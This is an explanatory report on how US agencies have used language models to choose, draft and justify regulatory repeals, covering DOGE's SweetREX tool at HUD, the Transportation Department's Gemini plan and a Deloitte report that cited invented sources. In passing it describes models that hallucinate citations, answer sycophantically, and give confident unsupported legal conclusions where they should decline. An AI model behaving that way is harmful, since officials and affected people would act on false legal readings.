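# Reliability and accountability of AI-assisted legal and regulatory decisions made at speed

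## What does it take to make or repeal a regulation, and where does a language model come in?

A regulation, or rule, is a binding provision that a government agency issues under power granted by a statute (a law passed by the legislature). Rules settle details such as how often an operator must test its brakes, which streams count as protected waters, and who may apply for a grant. An agency can also repeal, or "rescind", all or part of a rule, which changes the law just as a new rule does. Since 2025, several government bodies, most of them in the United States, have begun to give parts of this work to language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini that produce text by predicting likely continuations of their input. Officials have used or proposed them to pick rules for repeal, draft the repeal documents, and write the reasons for ending individual grants, all much faster than legal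 staff could. This speed raises questions about whether the legal reasoning is reliable and who is accountable if it is wrong.

### From statute to rule to decision

In the United States, Congress passes a statute that sets up a programme and leaves an agency to fill in the details. Congress delegates largely because agencies have the technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency issues rules under the statute, then applies the statute and the rules to particular people and firms, for example by granting a licence or ending a grant. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) covers both activities but defines them separately. In the text published in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, "rule making" is the process for "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule",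 and "adjudication" is the process that ends in an order, which is a final disposition of a matter other than rule making.

Every agency rule or decision needs legal authority, which is a power or duty in a statute. Suppose a statute says that a transport agency "shall" set inspection standards for life rafts on ferries and "may" set standards for crew training. The agency has issued rules that require operators to inspect rafts every six months, crews to hold a raft drill every month, and ferry cafés to print calorie counts on their menus. The statute requires some rule on raft inspection, permits the drill rule, and does not authorise the calorie rule.

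The agency's power to repeal differs for each rule. It may drop the drill if it has good reasons. It has a legal ground for dropping the calorie counts whether or not they do any good. But simply deleting the raft rule would leave a statutory duty unmet, and an agency may have no authority to repeal a rule that a statute requires (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, 2021). The agency could still change the inspection interval from six months to twelve, because the statute does not set the interval.

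Real statutes mix these elements. GAO's *Regulatory Burden* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 27 requirements that companies had complained about and that agencies had blamed, at least partly, on Congress. The auditors concluded that the statute left the agency no discretion in 13 cases, some in 12 and broad discretion in 2. The sample probably overrepresents required rules, since it includes only cases where the agency had already blamed the statute. In the 12 mixed cases, the statute often fixed some features of the requirement and left others, such as how often a firm must report, to the agency.

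The duty can also come from a law other than the one that authorizes the regulation. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation kept its fuel-economy standard for light trucks at 20.7 miles per gallon because an appropriations act had barred it from spending money on any standard that differed from the existing one. Anyone who read only the fuel-economy statute would have concluded that the department had a choice.

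People disagree about which rules are unauthorised. Executive Order 14219 (Federal Register, 2025) gave agency heads 60 days to identify several classes of suspect regulation, including any that rest on something other than the "best reading" of the statute. Lawyers can argue for years over what the best reading is. A person or program that sorts rules into "required", "permitted" and "unauthorised" is making legal judgments, some of them contestable, even when the output is only a list of labels.

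### One repeal, step by step

Suppose the agency wants to end the monthly raft drill. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must repeal a rule by the same procedures it used to issue it. Bowers and Sheffner describe a repeal as in effect a new rule that replaces the old one. Even delaying a published rule's effective date normally requires the full procedure.

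Agency lawyers begin by establishing whether the statute requires, permits or forbids the planned change. They also check whether other provisions rely on the one being changed. If a licensing rule for ferry captains refers to "a crew that has completed the monthly drill", removing the drill requirement leaves the licensing rule referring to a drill that no longer exists. The lawyers also settle what the law will be afterwards, since a repeal can restore an older rule or leave nothing in its place. When the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers repealed their 2015 definition of "waters of the United States" in 2019, they restored the older regulations, then replaced those with a new definition the following April. A 2017 repeal by the Department of Agriculture removed a paragraph without replacing it.

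The agency then writes the draft. The operative text may be a single line, and nearly all the work goes into the preamble, the published explanation of what the agency is doing and why. According to Bowers and Sheffner, an agency repealing a rule must acknowledge and explain its change of policy, give good reasons for it, address earlier factual findings that point the other way, and consider people who have relied on the old rule. If the agency found ten years ago that drills saved lives, it has to address that finding in the preamble.

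If a rule counts as "significant", the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, for review before publication. OIRA staff review the content and any cost-benefit analysis, and circulate the draft to other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, part of their job is to make sure the rule fits the President's policy preferences. So OIRA can catch muddled drafts and conflicts between agencies, but it is probably a weaker check on a repeal that the White House has asked for.

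The agency then opens the proposal to notice and comment. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, cites its legal authority, and typically gives the public at least 30 days to respond. Anyone may comment. A ferry company can say what the drill costs, and a captains' association can point out the licensing rule that everyone had overlooked. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones. If the rule is significant, OIRA reviews it again before the agency publishes the final version with its answers. Final rules generally take effect at least 30 days after publication, though a repeal that lifts a restriction can take effect at once.

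Anyone the repeal harms can challenge it in court. A judge may vacate (annul) the repeal if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure, or made an "arbitrary" or "capricious" decision. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court uses the administrative record, which is all the material the decision-makers considered, to judge whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. Vacating the repeal would ordinarily restore the earlier law, including the monthly drill.

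Agencies can sometimes skip the comment stage. The APA exempts rules about grants, benefits and contracts, among others, and it allows an agency to dispense with comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments later, or a direct final rule, which takes effect unless somebody objects. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that the administration has stretched these exceptions to deregulate quickly. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had gone through no notice and comment. That figure alone doesn't show a change of practice, since earlier administrations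 also used the exceptions, for instance to require COVID-19 vaccination of health-care staff. They make a stronger argument about timing, which is that a repeal that takes effect immediately can cause harm before any outsider has had a chance to find a mistake in it.

### What a language model does with a legal question

A lawyer at the ferry agency might type, "Does the statute require the monthly drill rule?" This text is the prompt. The software around the model usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and may add documents. The model converts all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This process does not by itself check the answer against the statute book.

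A language model's output depends on what its parameters retain from training and on the text it is given. Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, observes in a lay assessment, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, that models are often excellent on concepts that people have written about at length but may do poorly on specific facts. For example, a model can probably explain arbitrary-and-capricious review well, but it may get a subsection on ferry drills wrong unless it is given the text.

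The other store is the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at one time. Administrative records and preambles are long, and Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, warn that models may struggle to process long documents accurately. Many systems therefore use retrieval, in which a search program picks out the passages that look most relevant to the question and places them in the prompt. This helps a great deal when the search finds the right passage. But legal texts spread the answer to one question across definitions, exceptions and cross-references, and a definition forty pages away may share almost no words with the question, so the search can miss it. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on fire-safety regulations and found that conventional retrieval falls short on such linked material.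 When the context was incomplete, the models often gave unsupported answers when they should have declined to answer.

A language model's answer also depends partly on chance. The software normally picks among the likely tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it should always take the most probable token and so give the same answer to the same question, but in practice the answers still vary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 hard questions from real cases, each asking which of two parties should win, and put identical questions to leading models several times at temperature zero. The models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other. They were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, now well out of date, so the study shows that the problem exists but doesn't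 measure it in current systems. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that the wording varied much more than the answers did across repeated runs, although in one extreme case, an open model on college mathematics, the gap between maximum and minimum accuracy was 72 percentage points.

Ascher suggests asking the model the same question more than once, because disagreement between the answers exposes uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model can give the same wrong answer every time if the prompt omits the decisive cross-reference.

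Three more terms describe how errors occur and go unnoticed. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or cites something nonexistent, such as an invented court case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, and a prompt like "explain why this rule is not required by statute" encourages it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and confident, polished prose makes it worse. All three can vary in degree. Ascher reports that one 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments when its system prompt called for candour. This was one lawyer's informal trial, but it is a reason not to assume that every model will argue whatever its user asks.

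### Where a model can enter, and what a mistake costs

A language model can come in as early as the choice of which regulations to repeal. DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that the Trump administration created in January 2025 to cut costs, proposed using one to help rescind half of all federal regulations. At this stage, wrongly listing a rule for repeal does more harm than missing one. If the model misses an obsolete rule, the rule stays in force and nobody is worse off than before. If it lists the raft inspection rule as "not required", the agency may try to repeal a rule it has no power to remove. A careful lawyer can still catch the mistake later, provided that the agency treats the list as suggestions.

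A mistake in reading the legal authority does the most damage, because every later step depends on that reading. A repeal that breaches a statutory duty is unlawful however well its preamble is written, and a court can undo all the work that followed. The reading is also hard to check. Ascher proposes that agencies avoid using a model where verifying the output takes as much effort as doing the analysis afresh. For example, a lawyer can readily confirm that a rule is consistent with one named case, but not that it is consistent with all relevant precedent. The claim that no statute requires a rule is similarly hard to verify, because someone has to search everywhere the duty might be, including appropriations acts.

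Using a language model to draft rules carries risks even though a person can read the draft. The Department of Transportation's general counsel reportedly expects Gemini to produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes, as Ascher recounts in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). If the preamble contains an invented citation or misdescribes a study, challengers can use the error to argue that the rule is arbitrary and capricious. Omissions are harder to notice. The model may write a persuasive case for ending the drill but leave out the agency's own earlier finding that drills save lives, and nothing in the draft would alert a reviewer who works only from it.

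Agencies already use models to analyse public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments (Lee, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). The harm from a mistake depends on how staff use the output. One person whom Erickson (2026) interviewed about such tools won't let AI read the letters for them and uses it only as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find passages. An error in an index wastes some time, but a bad summary can cause staff to miss the captains' association's letter, and a court may strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a significant comment. Ascher recommends that agencies test a tool on old comment files and compare its summaries with what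 their own staff had found.

Individual decisions have the fewest safeguards before they take effect. When an agency ends a grant or a contract, it publishes no proposal and takes no public comments, and OIRA, which reviews rules, does not review the decision. According to Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, the administration has reportedly used AI to "munch" contracts it considered nonessential. If the model has misread what a grant is for, the first outsider able to notice is usually the recipient, who by then has lost the money and needs a lawyer to get it back.

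## Which government bodies have used AI to draft or repeal rules?

The clearest case is the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose employees confirmed in 2025 that it had used an AI tool to pick out regulations for repeal. The Department of Transportation has reportedly used AI to draft an aviation rule, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has used it to look for old policies to withdraw. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) claimed that AI was used more widely than this. It is still unclear whether any of this work led to a rule being repealed.

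### The pressure for speed

Two executive orders from early 2025 pushed agencies to repeal rules quickly. Executive Order 14192 required them to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). For example, a ferry agency that wants a new rule on life jackets has to find ten old rules to remove, even if it thinks none of them are bad.

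Executive Order 14219 gave agencies 60 days, until April 2025, to identify suspect regulations. It required every agency to review all of its regulations, and it told DOGE and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to draw up the list of rules to rescind or scale back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* (2025). A later memorandum gave priority to rules that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Two months is a short time for lawyers to check all of an agency's regulations against ten decisions.

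DOGE told HUD staff that many departments had missed the 60-day deadline, that its software could finish the task in a few weeks, and that every agency could then "easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio". These claims appear in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of files that the department released after a Freedom of Information Act request.

Neither deregulation order seems to have required agencies to use AI for this. In its 2025 AI policies, the administration urged agencies to adopt the technology faster, but ProPublica found that none of the policies explicitly called for writing regulations with it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, came closer in its *Policy Review Playbook* of February 2025. According to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, GSA urged other agencies in the playbook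 to use automation to remove or revise "outdated" rules and directives. Democracy Forward obtained many of the records on this subject, but it is a legal group that opposes the administration, so its interpretations need more caution than the documents themselves.

### DOGE's plan to repeal half of all regulations

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* published DOGE slides, dated 1 July, on a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". DOGE wanted to screen about 200,000 federal regulations and repeal half of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. According to Fox Business's *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, agencies would finish their lists by 1 September and write the proposals that month. OIRA would approve the proposals in October, and the agencies would close the comment periods and issue final rules in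 November and December.

That schedule left agencies little time to consider public comments. An agency that got OIRA's approval at the end of October and then took comments for the usual 30 days would have had only December to read them, answer the significant ones and send any significant rule back to OIRA, all for its share of 100,000 repeals.

According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE stated in the slides that its tool had identified 100,000 regulations that "can be deleted". That is half of all federal regulations, the same as the target, so it looks more like a goal than the result of a legal screening. The slides also apparently named only two agencies that had tried the tool, though DOGE may have run it on the whole federal rulebook by then.

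DOGE's estimate of the savings has a similar weakness. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that DOGE put the cost of complying with federal regulations at $3.1 trillion a year, and the saving from repealing half of them at $1.5 trillion, about half the cost. This would be right only if the repealed rules cost as much on average as the ones that stayed, and there is no reason to expect that when the tool looks for rules that no statute requires.

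HUD was one of the two agencies. DOGE claimed that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or more than a hundred each working day. A section is a numbered unit of regulation, often a page or less, and one rule can contain dozens. Three HUD employees confirmed to the *Post* that the department had recently used the tool. They put the amount at hundreds of lines of regulation, possibly more than 1,000, a rough figure that is at least compatible with DOGE's. One employee added that the tool had misread the law several times.

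The other agency was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. DOGE claimed that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" there. The press accounts of the *Post* story mention no bureau employee who confirmed this. It is unclear from the percentage how many documents the tool wrote or whether the bureau published any.

The White House did not deny the plan, but spokesman Harrison Fields told Fox Business that "no single plan has been approved or greenlit by the White House" and that the work was at an early stage. He also praised the "DOGE experts creating these plans".

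### How SweetREX worked at HUD

Staff at HUD knew the tool as SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, who built it. The Independent, citing *WIRED*, reported that DOGE had placed Sweet at the department to rewrite its regulations with AI while he was still an undergraduate with no government experience. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* adds that he was in his third year of an economics degree.

SweetREX is very probably the tool in the July slides. HUD's reviewer guide is titled "SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool", which combines the two names, and both the slides at HUD and those the *Post* obtained include the phrase "Writing is automated".

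For each section of a regulation, the software used the regulation's own citations, where agencies list the statutes they rely on, to choose which statutes to retrieve. It fetched their text from the website of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, and gave it to the model. If the fuel-economy standard for light trucks had gone through this process, the model would probably not have seen the appropriations act that barred the Department of Transportation from changing the standard.

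The model also received instructions, which DOGE described as more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering". HUD withheld the slide on how strict the compliance test was but released the nine criteria. DOGE derived them from Executive Order 14219 and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

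Four of the criteria concern legal power, such as whether the regulation lacks a basis in the best reading of the statute or settles a major issue without clear authorisation. Three concern policy: whether the regulation costs private parties more than it benefits the public, impedes innovation or economic development, or burdens small businesses. The last two cover regulations that merely repeat the statute and regulations that classify people by race. DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts. These contain little evidence about whether a housing rule's costs exceed its benefits, so the model's answers on the policy criteria probably came from general associations in its training data.

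The first of five steps in HUD's workflow chart produces a spreadsheet with one row for each section. Each row gives the model's recommendation to keep the section, delete it or delete part of it, along with a reason and a YES or NO on whether the section is "statutorily required". For a partial deletion, the model also marks the clauses to remove. One example in the reviewer guide is a regulation on sugar marketing, with brackets around a clause that penalises processors who knowingly sell more than their allocation. Sugar allocations have nothing to do with housing, so someone had apparently run the tool on agricultural regulations as well, although this doesn't establish that the Department of Agriculture used it.

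HUD's policy staff then review each row and can agree, disagree, or exclude the section because, for instance, another rulemaking already covers it. DOGE told them to treat the proposed deletions as the default, so a section marked NO goes onto the delete list unless someone objects. This default matters because a single YES or NO covers two different legal situations. At the ferry agency, the permitted raft drill and the unauthorised calorie counts would both get a NO, although only the drill needs a policy reason for its repeal. A reviewer who wants to keep the drill may still argue that it is necessary "for another reason".

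Text that staff type into the spreadsheet can end up in the legal documents. According to the guide, staff can explain a change "as you would to a co-worker", and the model uses the explanation when it drafts the notice. Staff also fill in a column recommending a procedure for each repeal: a notice of proposed rulemaking if the repeal might be controversial, a direct final rule if it looks routine, or an interim final rule if it is urgent. That recommendation is a first opinion on whether the public will be able to comment before the repeal takes effect.

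In the second step, the software produces a marked-up copy of the regulation that shows the deletions, and program staff finalize the delete plan. In the third, the software drafts the documents for publication, including the preamble. DOGE planned to supply both a proposal and a direct final rule every time because drafting the second took little extra effort. The chart's first task for attorneys is to review and rewrite these drafts before they go to OIRA. Elsewhere in the files, their role starts earlier. The spreadsheet has a column for the lead counsel's sign-off on each section, and DOGE promised to go over staff's changes with attorneys present "at times", when they were available.

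In the fourth step, after the public has commented, the software groups similar comments and drafts responses. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft of the rule within a few minutes. In the fifth step, it goes through earlier "notifications" (probably notices that HUD had issued under the old regulations) and drafts updates for staff and attorneys to finish.

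DOGE claimed that its AI tool would cut the time needed by more than 90%. One slide gives the saving as 93%, or fifteen times the output. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports an estimate that staff time would fall from roughly 36 hours to 2.4, and describes this as the saving for comment review alone. The estimate more likely covers the whole process for one section, because 2.4 is exactly one fifteenth of 36, which matches the slide's fifteenfold figure.

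These were at least partly forecasts. DOGE's slide gives 1 August as the date for the comment tool and 1 September for the tool that drafts final rules, so neither seems to have been ready when DOGE calculated the saving. The slide also reduces the time for drafting the rulemaking documents from ten hours per section to half an hour, which is hard to believe because the workflow requires attorneys to review and rewrite them. The files were also sales material. In one comparison sheet, DOGE credits its tool with all thirteen listed features and an unnamed "Other ai" with none.

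There is good evidence that HUD carried out the first step, but the evidence for the later steps consists only of charts and promises. Democracy Forward obtained HUD emails from late May and early June 2025 in which Scott Langmack forwarded a thread called "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets", with instructions for reviewing a spreadsheet that staff had already received. The instructions mention only "the system", which Democracy Forward inferred meant AI. Files that HUD released later support this inference because they contain the same wording alongside the SweetREX guide.

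Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), which carries the first report on HUD's files by the news outlet the *Lever*, states that officials planned to use the tool to write new federal statutes. However, the workflow in the files covers only regulations and their accompanying notices.

### The Transportation Department's plan to draft with Gemini

The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write rules, whereas DOGE's tool was mainly for removing them. The department chose a general-purpose model, its own version of Google's Gemini. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, told ProPublica that the plan was not in development when he left in August 2025. By December the department was demonstrating AI rule-writing to more than 100 employees, including division heads, senior attorneys and rule writers.

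One attendee recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, where binding rules are published. The omission might be minor for a repeal, whose operative text can be one line, but in a new rule on brakes or pipelines that text is what operators have to obey.

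A model that starts from a few keywords, as in the demonstration, has no access to the agency's actual reasons or earlier findings unless the software also retrieves the relevant records. Without those records, it can only generate reasons that sound like the ones agencies usually give. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the content of preambles as "word salad".

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a meeting in January 2026 that he wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. He thought this was possible because getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. Complex regulations can take months or years to write, but much of that time probably goes into gathering evidence, analysing costs and settling disagreements, which a faster first draft doesn't shorten.

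Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, told the meeting, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," and added, "We want good enough." He also talked of "flooding the zone". His remarks show what he intended, but they don't show how rule writers went on to use the tool, and careful staff could still turn a poor draft into a sound rule. However, the department has fewer people to do this, having lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

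There is evidence of only one case of actual use. A staffer who had been briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that it had not yet published. ProPublica does not report what the rule covers, how much of the text the model wrote, or how heavily staff revised it.

Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Neither he nor the department responded to ProPublica's questions, and the White House did not answer when asked whether other agencies would follow. Four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no plan for them to do so, and two of the four doubted Zerzan's claim. One called it "very much a marketing thing". These accounts are a reason to treat the plan as the department's own initiative, possibly an exaggerated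 one, and not as proof of a government-wide programme.

### Searching old policies at Veterans Affairs

Agencies also have thousands of policies that are not binding rules, such as guidance on how staff should handle a type of claim. They can generally withdraw these without notice and comment, so they can act on an AI-generated list much sooner.

In April 2025, *WIRED* asked the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about a leaked memo. VA press staff drafted a reply saying that the department was using AI to search thousands of documents from previous administrations for policies that were unlawful, against veterans' interests, or inconsistent with the Trump administration's priorities. Employees were then deciding which of these policies to revise, rescind or reverse. This is better evidence than a sales slide because the department was describing current practice, but it was also writing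 for the press and had a reason to stress the human role.

FedScoop separately reported that GSA had told other agencies by email that it had rescinded or revised more than 36 policies, eliminating or changing 100,286 words. In the quoted passage, GSA doesn't attribute these changes to AI, so the number can't be used to measure what such tools achieve. DOGE also advertised a word count as a feature of SweetREX. A word count shows how much text an agency has cut, but a short clause on raft inspections may matter more than fifty pages on an abandoned programme.

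### Has any repeal been traced to a tool?

A person familiar with the released files told FedScoop that neither the files nor the Federal Register makes clear whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool, and its press office did not respond when FedScoop asked whether the department had deployed it. HUD has withheld more than 100 documents on how DOGE staff there used AI to choose regulations, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. To check whether the tool influenced a rule, an outsider would need the spreadsheet rows for particular sections to compare with the notices HUD later published.

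AI-drafted repeals might be easier to identify at the consumer finance bureau. DOGE reportedly claimed that its tool wrote all of the bureau's deregulatory documents over some period. If that is true, the tool wrote every repeal the bureau published from that batch. But the reported claim doesn't include the dates or the documents.

Government-wide totals of repealed rules would not show how many repeals involved AI. Agencies were already under orders to repeal ten regulations for each new one, and they could do so with ordinary legal staff, so repeals could have risen without AI. The units also differ. HUD's 1,083 is the number of sections the tool assessed, and many of these may have ended up as "keep". A single final rule can remove one section or several hundred, so dividing a count of final rules by DOGE's target of 100,000 would give a meaningless percentage.

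In 2026, Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* described the administration as still pursuing many deregulatory actions and promising large savings in its regulatory plan for the year. The article covers a panel sponsored by the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, a left-leaning alliance of regulatory groups. The speakers warned that AI could take over more steps in rulemaking. Their main example of actual AI use was DOGE's use of ChatGPT to assess humanities grants, which came to light through a lawsuit and did not involve a rule.

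## How do language models misread what the law requires?

HUD's workflow depends on the YES or NO that the tool enters for each section under "statutorily required". A proper answer requires finding every statute that bears on the rule, working out which ones require action and which only permit it, applying the definitions and exceptions, and checking how courts have interpreted the text and whether it has been amended. A model can go wrong at any of these steps and still sound just as confident. In a repeal, a wrong conclusion drawn from genuine legal texts is more dangerous than an invented citation, which is the best-known error but also the easiest to detect. Models released in 2025 still often drew such conclusions on hard questions, even when researchers gave them the right statute.

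### Where the reading goes wrong

SweetREX retrieved only the statutes that each regulation cites as its authority, according to HUD's files. Those citations are a poor guide to duties because agencies often cite a general grant of power. *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* (McLaughlin and Scacchi) describes a database that uses a model to link every part of the federal regulations to the statutes it cites. It classes 37% of more than 56,000 links as broad, open-ended grants, and the most cited of these, a provision of the tax code, appears 3,775 times. Suppose the ferry agency's raft rule cites only a clause that lets the agency "make such rules as are necessary". A model that sees only that clause will probably answer NO, even though the duty to set raft standards is in the next chapter of the same statute.

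Language models can misread "shall" and "may" even when the right statute is in the prompt. "The agency shall promote safe ferry travel" imposes a duty, but doesn't require the agency to issue a regulation on rafts. "The agency shall issue such standards as it finds necessary" requires a regulation only if the agency finds that one is necessary. A model that relies on the word "shall" would mark both as requiring a regulation. It could also miss a duty that Congress wrote without the word, such as a provision that no ferry may sail until the agency has set a raft standard.

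HUD's reviewer guide contains a hint that SweetREX confused a power to regulate with a duty to do so. In one screenshot, a reviewer who disagrees with the tool would be voting to delete the section, so the tool must have answered YES. The visible part of its explanation cites a provision of agricultural law as "authorizing" something, which would make the rule permitted but not required. The rest is cut off and may have named a real duty. McLaughlin and Scacchi's database is designed to avoid this confusion, with separate labels for regulations that a statute directly mandates and those that it only authorizes.

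Definitions and exceptions can reverse an answer that seemed obvious. The ferry statute says that the agency "may" set standards for crew training, so the monthly raft drill looks optional. But suppose a definitions section provides that a raft "inspection" includes a test launch by the crew. Part of the drill now falls under the mandatory inspection standards. If another section exempts ferries on inland lakes, the duty disappears again for those boats. The correct answer is then "partly", with a different answer for each kind of vessel, and a single YES or NO can't hold it. (Some of these links run through other regulations and not through the statute, which causes further errors of its own.)

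One HUD employee described misreadings of this general kind to the *Washington Post*. The tool had marked some regulatory language as going beyond the statute, but "the AI read the language wrong, and it is actually correct", according to the account quoted by The Daily Beast. According to Thubron, the tool's output included claims that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law. These errors were all harmful because they counted against lawful rules. The employee mentioned "a couple places", and the tool had assessed about a thousand sections, but these numbers don't give an error rate because they include only the errors that one person noticed and chose to mention.

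The last step is to use the current version of the law. Fetching the text from the US Code's website should have protected SweetREX against most outdated wording. A model answering from memory lacks this protection and can apply an old version, because its training data may contain several versions of a provision and far more discussion of the old one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) examines this failure using published Chinese judgments and official statutory texts.

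Court decisions are harder to cover than amendments because they can change what a statute requires without changing its text. For example, a court might have held years ago that the ferry agency's duty to inspect rafts includes watching a crew launch one. SweetREX's listed inputs included no court decisions, so any case law in the analysis had to come from the model's training or the instructions.

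Errors at these four steps add up. A tool that got each step right 95% of the time would get all four right only about 81% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

### Why *Loper Bright* gives a model no checklist

*Loper Bright*, one of the sources of DOGE's criteria, overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, but the ruling doesn't establish what any particular statute means. Judges still work that out from text, context and history, which lawyers often interpret differently.

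The Court also accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left the choice to the agency. Congress can let the agency define a term, tell it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the opinion only "vaguely articulates a number of different nonexclusive categories" of such delegation, and called it "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments about them. If the ferry statute allows "appropriate" training standards, the agency can probably require a monthly drill but probably can't require deckhands to have an engineering degree. Neither the statute nor *Loper Bright* specifies where between those two requirements the agency's power ends.

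Courts must resolve even technical ambiguities. The National Housing Law Project (2024) notes in a primer on the decision that the parties and outside groups can supply the technical material in their submissions, so the court hears opposing arguments before it reaches its best reading. SweetREX had the statute and DOGE's instructions, and nobody argued for keeping the regulation until a staff member opened the spreadsheet.

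The Court left in place the earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. A housing rule that a court approved in 1995 may therefore still be lawful even if a fresh reading of the statute would cast doubt on it. A model that compares the rule only with the statute would not take that decision into account.

"Infeasible" may be too strong, because a good model can set out the competing readings of a statute and the arguments for each, which helps a lawyer who has to choose between them. But until a court rules on a contested reading, there is no settled answer to check the model against, so nobody can measure how often it is right. The tests described below use only questions with known answers, so they leave out many of the disputes that matter most in a repeal.

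DOGE's criteria also don't match the question at the top of the column, which is whether a statute requires the rule. *Loper Bright* concerns whether a statute authorizes it. According to the *Post*'s report, as reproduced in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, the tool was to find rules "no longer required by law", which is a third question because it suggests that the law has changed. The policy criteria make the mismatch worse. An expensive raft inspection rule could fail the criterion on costs to private parties even though Congress ordered the agency to have one. An agency can't ignore a statutory command because of high costs, so a model that applied this criterion correctly would give the wrong legal answer.

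### Invented sources, distorted sources and wrong conclusions

An invented source is the easiest error to prove. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalizes job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic work that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). According to NDTV, it also contained a fabricated quotation from the Federal Court. Deloitte admitted using generative AI but said it had done so only in early drafts and that human experts had reviewed the final content. It agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee (about US$290,000).

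Outsiders found the errors. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that on 27 August 2025 the department passed on a journalist's questions about the report's case citations. Another enquiry, also released by DEWR, relayed a welfare academic's concerns about works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar. One was a supposed 2021 book on Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. The citation gave a publisher and page numbers, which made it look as if someone had consulted the book.

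DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department published a replacement report on 3 October 2025. Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department's secretary in a letter eleven days later. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

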